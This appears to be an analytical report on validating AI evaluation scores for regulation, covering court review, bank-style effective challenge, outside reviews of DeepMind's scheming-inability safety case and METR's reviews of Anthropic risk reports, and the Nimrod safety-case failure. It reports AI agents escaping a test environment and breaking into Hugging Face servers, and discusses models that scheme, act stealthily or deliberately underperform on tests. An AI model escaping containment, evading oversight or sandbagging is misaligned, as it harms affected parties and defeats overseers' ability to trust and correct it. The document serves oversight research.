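In 2019, the European Commission adopted a rule classifying some powders of the pigment as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The Commission relied on an expert committee of the European Chemicals Agency, and the committee relied heavily on one study that had found lung tumours. Manufacturers objected that the tumours might have come from overloading the lungs with powder. The committee had calculated the overload from the density of single particles. But very small particles clump together, and the clumps take up more space in the lung, so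 the calculation could underestimate the overload.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on August 1, 2025. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court went too far by deciding for itself the scientific question of whether the density figure was appropriate, but it was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

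Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes this as negative review, in which judges may identify an error in a technical assessment but may not determine the right answer. Altius admits that the distinction is subtle, and it may not always hold in practice. To say that the committee should have considered clumping, a judge must first decide that clumping matters, which requires some scientific judgment. Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification* reports that Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, had recommended overturning the annulment.

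The committee might reasonably have kept its classification if it had discussed clumping and given a sound reason for using the standard density. But a regulator could learn to mention every factor without letting any change its decision, and judges who are not allowed to settle scientific questions would find that hard to detect.

### A designation under the AI Act

Under the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). The panel must give reasons for its alerts, and those reasons would become part of the record.

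Developers can also add to the record. If a model meets the computing threshold, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The law, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". The developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model, but only with new evidence and at least six months after the designation, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers can challenge the designation in the General Court.

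Suppose the European Commission designates a model partly because it broke into 32 of 50 practice networks, and the developer objects that real companies have staff who notice intruders. Judges couldn't decide how many attacks those staff would stop, but they could annul the designation if the Commission had ignored the objection and the objection could have changed the outcome. The Commission has written that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. A developer could therefore complain if the Commission tested the model with tools its users would never have and didn't explain why.

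Suppose Congress lets a US agency require extra security for models that exceed a hacking threshold, and the agency chooses the same test. An American court would want some evidence that the practice networks resemble real ones, and a specific answer to the objection about staff. If the agency had designed the test for models that run commands themselves but also applied it to models that only give advice, it would repeat EPA's mistake with potliner. It would have to adjust the test for those models or show that the results were still meaningful.

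A record with the following contents would probably survive in either place:

- the reasons for choosing this test, written before the decision, with its known limits and the models it suits;
- some real-world evidence for the extrapolation, such as attacks that required the tested skills;
- measured variation between runs and teams, and error rates with a clear definition of an error;
- an answer to each serious objection, especially any from independent experts whose advice the regulator rejected;
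- a response to any evidence that the test has failed in practice.

This covers most of a validity argument, except for the cut score, which needs its own explanation. But the standard of proof is much lower than Kane's, and judges have sometimes accepted a poorly explained number. McGarity and Wagner describe a case in which EPA limited small refineries to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol without adequately explaining the figure. The judges searched the record, found a justification and upheld the limit. A regulator could therefore win in court with an argument that a measurement specialist would reject.

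### Decisions that courts rarely review

American courts generally review only an agency's final actions, those with direct consequences for whoever is suing. McGarity and Wagner give the example of EPA's assessment that second-hand tobacco smoke causes cancer. A trial court struck it down, but an appeals court threw out the tobacco industry's case. EPA had no power to regulate indoor air, so the assessment was not a final action. If a US agency tested AI models and published the scores without attaching any duty to them, developers would probably have difficulty challenging the scores in court for the same reason.

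Courts have even less power to review a company's decision under its own policy, because arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to government agencies. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, no outsider could ask a judge whether the company had considered all the relevant factors. The same was true of OpenAI's decision about Astra.

Courts can still examine company decisions indirectly. If the Commission took action against a developer over an inadequate Model Report, judges could review the Commission's decision and, through it, some of the developer's reasoning. California's attorney general can sue large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks, but a developer whose framework leaves the final judgement to an internal committee could comply even if its argument was very weak.

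## Who would review the arguments

Courts seldom see a developer's reasoning about its own tests, so someone else has to check it, preferably before the developer acts on it. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because the model broke into only 10 of 50 practice networks. A useful reviewer would read the records of the 40 failures and run the test again with better tools. If the score rose from 20% to 50%, the reviewer would need to be free to publish the result, and the developer would have to respond to it before lifting any restriction. A reviewer who can only read and comment may still improve the argument, but outsiders have less reason to trust it.

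### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. Since 2011, US regulators have wanted these models to face "effective challenge", which in practice has usually meant review by people who did not build them. The regulators replaced their guidance on April 17, 2026, but kept this idea. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the right knowledge, enough independence, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

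An AI company's closest equivalent to a bank's model is the test with its cut score, because it turns the records of 50 attempts into an estimate of danger. The challengers should therefore be separate from the team that designed the test as well as the team that trained the AI model.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve says it is sound practice to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use. A developer could treat a new hacking test similarly. A high score would trigger a duty immediately, but a low score would not lift one until someone had challenged the test.

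The new guidance is a weaker precedent than the old one. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the 2011 version, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the new version, a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announces plans to ask for information about how banks use these technologies.

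Bank reviewers can also compare a model's predictions with what happened, for example by counting how many borrowers defaulted. AI reviewers mostly lack this advantage.

Few AI companies have promised anything like effective challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the safety policies of seven of 12 companies 0% for the role of internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. The scores are based on the written policies, and some companies may do more than those describe.

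### Four kinds of reviewer

The table compares an internal review team with three alternatives. The entries are judgements, because nobody has tried all four on the same argument.

| Reviewer | Access | Competence | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the developer | Almost everything, including unreleased models and colleagues | Strong on the company's own models, weaker on specialist fields | Weak, because the developer employs them | Days, since they can start while tests are running |
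| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Strong, but in few organisations | Moderate, because the developer can end the contract | Days to months |
| Government institute or EU AI Office | Legal powers in the EU, often voluntary cooperation elsewhere | Depends on whether it can compete with companies for staff | Strong towards developers, but open to political pressure | Weeks to months |
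| Standing peer panel | Documents, unless a law provides more | Can combine security, biology, measurement and safety engineering | Strong, if developers don't choose the members | Usually months |

Only a developer's own team is likely to be fast enough to review every score before a decision. Outside reviewers could concentrate on scores that would lift an obligation, because the developer benefits from those. A peer panel would be most useful for judging a test that many developers share, much as toxicology panels review a method once for everyone.

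The reviewers also differ in how much power they have over the decision. The AI Office has legal powers, and management can grant an internal team a veto. An outside evaluator can usually only publish its findings.

Anthropic is trying a mix of the internal and outside arrangements. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

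Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisor. The charge of closeness is also fair, but METR's ties have not stopped it from publishing several disagreements with Anthropic.

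### How six outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can find serious faults with much less access than METR has. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes what six people found by working mostly from published documents. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's time. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

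According to the safety case, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm inside the company even if it had bad goals. The reasoning was that it would need both to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have at least basic awareness of its own situation, such as how its developer was using it. DeepMind's tests suggested that it had neither ability, though lacking one would have been enough for the argument to hold.

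Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't all follow the first person to speak. The team then checked the scope of the case and made its own list of ways the model could cause harm. Two members each examined the logic of one branch and criticised each other's work. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, because developers tend to look for evidence that it is safe.

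The safety case lacked several basic facts. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it had supported a real decision or was only research. The case did not define severe harm, so they used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't do severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure refutes the premise as DeepMind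 worded it.

### Building a counter-case

A *counter-case* is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that harm will occur. The reviewers brainstormed counter-cases, chose the three most promising, and developed each with its own claims and evidence. A complete argument is harder for the developer to dismiss than a list of separate doubts.

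One counter-case is that DeepMind assumed people would supervise the model at least as well as they supervise employees, but did not specify who would review its work or who could stop it. AI systems can also produce far more work than people can check. Another counter-case is that testing a finished model is never enough, a view Feakins and colleagues share. The company would also need to provide evidence that it controls later changes and that commercial pressure won't weaken its safeguards.

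The remaining counter-case is about the test results, and any one of its six sub-arguments would be enough if it were strong. One sub-argument is that high-risk industries typically want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. Testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, so those industries don't rely on tests alone.

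### Why the test results gave only weak support

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably succeed at these tests, but only weakly supported the extrapolation, in Kane's sense, that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

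Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a setting to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Most of the tests lasted one session, so they would miss awareness that built up over many sessions.

As an invented example, suppose a model without awareness fails each test 95% of the time, and a model that has awareness but is clumsy with tools fails 60% of the time. If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model lacks awareness, one failure raises that to 61%. Eleven independent failures would raise it to more than 99%, but three would raise it to only 80%. Even 80% is too high if the same clumsiness explains all three failures.

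The evidence on stealth had similar problems. The reviewers thought two of the five tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform, but offered no argument that this model hadn't.

These ratings are subjective, and the reviewers decided not to put numbers on them. The two who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped them think, but that its output was less useful. The team also held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be unfair if DeepMind meant it as research. Still, anyone can check that the tests overlap, and the overlap would weaken the argument under any standard.

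Many of the faults were visible on first reading, especially to the most experienced reviewers. If the reviewers had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back at once and asked for what was missing. That would have saved time, which matters because one round of review took three months and DeepMind expected the case to cover only immediate successors within four months.

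### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests and other information supported that conclusion.

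METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerns the same model, was more favourable. It found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR saw an unredacted version of the report. In both cases, METR reviewed the report twice and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the later draft.

The disagreement in November was more consequential. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written in its stock offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating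 AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met that threshold, based on METR's separate assessment of the company's pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment and saw only the public version.

Readers learned of METR's view almost four months after the date it concerned. METR estimates that AI time horizons double about every four months.

Faster reviews tend to be less thorough. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also drew on earlier work, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

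Most of these reviews involved one evaluator and one developer, and they happened because the developer agreed to them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

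### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also needs employees who will explain what the documents leave out. A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this cooperation can be. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

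OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also said that it did not dismiss them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

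Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a rule. If OpenAI is right, experienced staff ignored or misunderstood its limits on what they could share. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose a job for helping a reviewer the company invited. In either case, a cautious colleague might now tell METR less, and METR might never find out what it had missed.

A developer and its reviewer could reduce this danger by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may discuss. Someone outside the employees' management chain could decide doubtful cases quickly. The reviewer should also be free to report publicly that the developer restricted or ended the reviewer's contact with particular staff, even if it can't publish what they said.

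### Too few reviewers

The EU code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, so a shortage of reviewers can weaken scrutiny. Suppose 15 developers each release three models a year and make arguments about three kinds of danger for each model. If each of the 135 arguments took as much work as the DeepMind review, one round of review would need 45 full-time reviewers. That isn't many compared with a bank regulator's staff, but they would need an unusual mix of skills, and many would be busy at once because competitors often release models close together.

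*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests training more reviewers by having newcomers work under an experienced leader. They would practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, then compare their findings with that team's. Some of the six reviewers in the DeepMind review had never worked on a safety case before.

### Keeping secrets without hiding weak arguments

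Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as details of their security systems. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer could use secrecy to hide a weak argument.

The DeepMind reviewers recommend that developers state that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. METR's agreements with Anthropic have moved in this direction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the internal report alone. Its older terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions. For the assessment of Anthropic's pace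 that METR published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise that developer. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without payment and reports raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but few evaluators could raise that much, and an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to grant access.

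Reviews could also be funded the way some bank supervision is. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from charges on the banks it supervises, and a bank can't withhold payment because it dislikes a finding. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator would choose the reviewer for each argument and pay them from it. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer choose a lenient reviewer or drop a strict one.

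## Do required arguments improve decisions or only add paperwork?

Paying for good reviewers makes sense only if written arguments lead to better decisions. Engineers have disagreed for years about whether safety cases improve decisions, and critics most often cite the loss of a British military aircraft.

### An aircraft that was safe on paper

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Design changes made over about 20 years, the last around 1989, had created this danger.

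Since 2002, regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

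According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. The MOD team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

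Most people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had no part in the safety case, and that few knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety". Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the content was right.

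The Nimrod had a legal requirement, a written argument and an independent reviewer, which make up most of the proposal for AI scores. An AI developer could fail in the same way by copying the argument for its last model, changing the numbers and hiring a reviewer who reads only the summary. The developer might also assume that a new model is safe because the earlier ones did no obvious harm.

But the review also concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter, written by the people who run the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them.

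A regulator could guard against part of this failure by requiring that a duty stay in place while any step of the argument lacks support. Under that rule, nobody could have signed off a safety case with 40% of its hazards open. The rule would not have caught the "Tolerable" rating, because that rating replaced a blank entry with a wrong one, and only someone who understood the aircraft and read the file could have spotted the error.

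### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a deeper criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of her main objections as confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore other evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that safety cases may be impossible to write without this bias. Feakins and colleagues report a similar complaint from the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

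A developer that reports only favourable results can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose it has ten independent tests, each of which wrongly clears a dangerous model 40% of the time. If the developer runs three tests and reports them all, there is a 6% chance that all three clear the model. If it runs all ten and reports only the favourable results, it has an 83% chance of getting at least three, without falsifying any. A validity argument therefore needs a complete list of the tests the developer ran, preferably written before testing began.

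Leveson (2014) prefers a fixed process, arguing in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, that a company following a required process can't choose which evidence to show the regulator. China's test for AI services has this advantage, since the standard sets the number of questions and the pass marks. But a fixed process can be the wrong one, as EPA's leaching test was for potliner, and then every company gets the wrong answer. A fixed process is also poorly suited to showing that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can list in advance every method that might elicit better performance from the model.

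In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, the safety consultant Peter Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, but says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore oil safety cases so rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Leveson gave no source for it, and Wilkinson says published North Sea data don't support it. However, Wilkinson worked on the rules in both countries and helped to build these systems. The data he cites also start several years after the British system did, so they can't show whether accidents fell when it began.

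Nimrod's adviser was formally independent but didn't challenge anything. One remedy is to require a counter-argument like the ones that outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote voluntarily.

### What studies of safety cases have found

Even supporters of safety cases admit that nobody has shown they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are from the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, but in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) they call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. They consider reports on large projects such as the Channel Tunnel little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of effectiveness they found, published by NASA in 2017, relied on interviews and a review of earlier literature, which contained very little systematic evidence.

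Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British regulations by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions differed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted they were worth the cost. But Vectra reviewed literature on perceived benefits and did not compare accident rates with and without safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of practice in several industries, called for research on effectiveness and cost.

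Major accidents are too rare for an ordinary trial to test whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose an oil platform without a safety case has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a safety case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 platform-years in each group. With 200 platforms in each group, the study would take more than 230 years.

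Habli and colleagues suggest studying how safety cases change what engineers do. They outline a comparison of three ways to justify aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the standard certification documents. Researchers would first measure how well engineers understood the ways the software could fail, then count safety incidents over five years. One plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument does little for familiar braking software but reduces incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. Nobody has run the study, but if this hypothesis is right, arguments should be particularly useful for AI.

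The reviews of AI companies' arguments don't show whether requiring them improves decisions either. In May, METR rejected Anthropic's evidence about automated research but agreed with its conclusion, and DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell whether the case they criticised had supported any decision. Toxicology has clearer examples of validation changing a decision, such as the oestrogen test that ICCVAM abandoned after laboratories failed to reproduce its results. It remains unclear whether the duty to validate hiring tests led employers to choose better people.

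An experiment on validity arguments for AI scores could be much cheaper than one on oil platforms, because researchers can use old AI models. They could collect past scores that other teams later showed to be far too low, along with scores that held up. Reviewers would decide whether to lift the duty after seeing the score and the test records, and half of them would also see a validity argument. If the argument raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 70%, about 93 reviewers in each group, each judging one case, would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The experiment wouldn't show whether developers test more carefully when they know they will have to write an argument, so a regulator could also introduce the requirement for some kinds of test before others and compare the two groups.

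### Models that change before the review is finished

One round of review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, nearly as long as AI time horizons now take to double. The developer may replace a model before reviewers finish with the argument about it, and the staff who wrote that argument will have had less time to test the new model.

Starting earlier helps with only some of the work. The third draft of the EU code would have required developers, within four weeks of first notifying the regulator, to submit forecasts of a model's abilities, its possible risks and their plans for assessing them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission, objected that training would often be unfinished by then and that the picture would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". That is a fair objection to predicting a model's scores. But a developer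 can and should decide before training which scores would count as dangerous, because it is easy to change that choice to suit the results once they are in.

Reusing arguments would save more time. According to MOD guidance, companies can reuse information from one safety case for similar systems and gain economies of scale. Suppose a full argument for a hacking test takes 12 weeks of work, nine on the test itself and three on the particular model. Writing 20 separate arguments would take 240 weeks, but sharing the part about the test would cut this to 69. But any mistake in the shared part would affect all 20 decisions. The shared part may also stop being true as models improve, for example if they learn to recognise the practice networks.

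If the duty stays in place until the argument is ready, slow paperwork delays exemptions but not safeguards. Developers of harmless models would have to wait for an exemption they deserve. This seems acceptable for a duty that is easy to meet, but if the duty is a ban on release, the regulator should commit to a deadline for its own review.

### Whether the science is ready

The same industry submission argued that the EU should not require outside assessment. It called the science of AI evaluation "nascent", said that few experts could assess models for systemic risks, and noted that researchers were still working out how to tell whether an outside test is valid. It proposed encouraging outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The final code kept the requirement, with its exception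 for developers that can't find anyone qualified.

Assessors are in short supply, and the submission was right to criticise some details. The draft gave a PhD as an example of a qualification for evaluators, with little evidence that people with PhDs run better tests. But the science is immature, and that weakens the developer's own tests just as much. If nobody can tell whether a hacking test is valid, a low score on it is a poor reason to lift a duty, and a developer writing an honest validity argument would admit that.

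The submission also asked the EU to drop the reporting of "near-misses", arguing that the scope of the term was unclear and that companies need their resources for confirmed incidents. Dropping it would save effort, but it would also discard some of the few real events that anyone could use to check test scores, so the science would stay immature for longer.

A more philosophical version of the objection is that nobody has a causal theory of how a model's abilities produce its scores, so there is nothing to validate the scores against. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) reply in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators can validate an opaque system by its results. A diagnostic tool can be trustworthy even if nobody can explain how it works, as long as its diagnoses are reliably correct.

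This reply works well for diagnosis because doctors can often find out later which patients had the disease. It works less well for dangerous abilities because the harmful outcomes are rare and nobody wants to cause more of them. Developers can still check the parts of an argument that have observable outcomes, such as whether a second team gets the same score or whether novices using the model succeed at harmless laboratory work. They have to rely on judgement for the rest, and should claim less as a result.

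### Large firms and unearned authority

A company with thousands of employees can easily find staff to write a new document, while a small competitor may have to take engineers off its product. If an argument costs $500,000 to write and review, that is 5% of a $10 million budget but only 0.005% of a $10 billion one. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that powerful companies have sometimes promoted complex standards to keep competitors out.

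This problem is limited under the EU code because the heavier obligations apply only to the most advanced models, which few small firms train. It would grow if the computing threshold covered hundreds of models. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel recommend publicly funded datasets and computing resources to help smaller firms validate their systems. A public body could also write the shared part of each argument, so that a small developer would supply only the part about its own model.

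Abdu and Jacobs worry more about authority. People trust a technical standard because experts and affected groups have agreed on it, and in most industries products are then tested against it. They argue that AI companies design the tests first and talk about them as though they were standards. A company that publishes a test of "fairness" or "safety" can then look like an expert on those subjects, even though nobody else agreed to its definition.

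Their evidence is a close reading of what companies and governments have written, and some of the readings are debatable. For example, they interpret testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a reason to delay regulation, but in the passage they quote he asks for funding to improve measurement and does not mention delay. They also don't measure whether this language makes officials trust tests more. Such an effect is still plausible, and a validity argument could make it worse, because a weak test may look better than it is when it comes with a neat table of warrants and evidence. Haddon-Cave saw safety-case diagrams yards long and warned of "false comfort in complexity".

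Better measurement alone wouldn't satisfy Abdu and Jacobs, because someone still has to decide whose harms count and how much. In a validity argument, the developer must at least state that choice, for example by saying that a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless restriction, so readers can object to it. But stating a value judgement doesn't give the developer the right to make it. Abdu and Jacobs want experts in the relevant harms and the people affected to help decide such questions before anyone designs a test. For scores that trigger legal duties, a regulator could set the relative weight of the two errors after public consultation and leave the developer to argue about the facts.

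To find out whether arguments lend false authority, researchers could show officials a weak test and a strong one, each with and without its argument. A good format should lower their confidence in the weak test but not in the strong one. If the format raises their confidence in both, the critics are right about that format.

### Matching the effort to the decision

Under EU law, a measure must be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* divides this into three requirements. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim with some minimum effectiveness. It must be necessary, meaning that any less restrictive measure would work less well. It must also be balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. According to the paper, regulators have no established method for deciding when a required evaluation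 meets these conditions.

The same questions of suitability, necessity and balance apply to requiring a written argument. The requirement is suitable only if someone with power over the decision will read the argument. It may be unnecessary if releasing the item-level results would expose the same faults with less work. Whether it is balanced depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

The MOD has a rule of thumb, which Habli and colleagues call the McDermid Square, for scaling the effort. The less familiar the problem and the solution, the more extensive the argument and evidence should be, and the more independent the people who check them. Under this rule, a familiar test of a slightly updated AI model might need a one-page argument and an internal reviewer, while a new test of a new kind of agent would need a full argument and outside reviewers. They present the square as a theory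 that researchers could test, and the other proposed remedies need testing too.

| Design | How it could fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort scaled to the stakes | Developers understate the stakes | Outsiders rate the stakes in a random sample of cases |
| One shared argument for a shared test | A single mistake affects every model | A new team attacks the argument each year and counts the serious faults |
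| Short form | The writer leaves out the weakest step | Researchers plant faults in short and long versions and count how many reviewers find |
| Expiry date | The developer changes only the date | An auditor checks whether anyone ran the test again |
| Mandatory counter-argument | The critic raises only minor points | Researchers plant serious faults and compare the critic with an ordinary reviewer |

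### When an argument is worth its cost

An argument can improve a decision only if it could plausibly contain a finding that changes the decision. Its value is roughly the chance of such a finding multiplied by the harm avoided by acting on it.

In the earlier expected-cost example, discovering that the test caught only 60% of dangerous models saved 8% of the cost of a needless duty per model tested. Discovering that it caught only 30% saved 68%. If a needless duty costs $10 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that the test has the fault and the review finds it, the argument is worth about $200,000 in the first case and $1.7 million in the second. If the argument costs $500,000, it is worth requiring only in the second case.

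This calculation leaves out two effects. Reviewers may wrongly overturn a good decision, which lowers the value. But developers who expect a review may fix a poor test before anyone sees it. A count of overturned decisions would not include those improvements, but a regulator might notice them if, after the requirement began, first-time scores rose or second teams found less to add.

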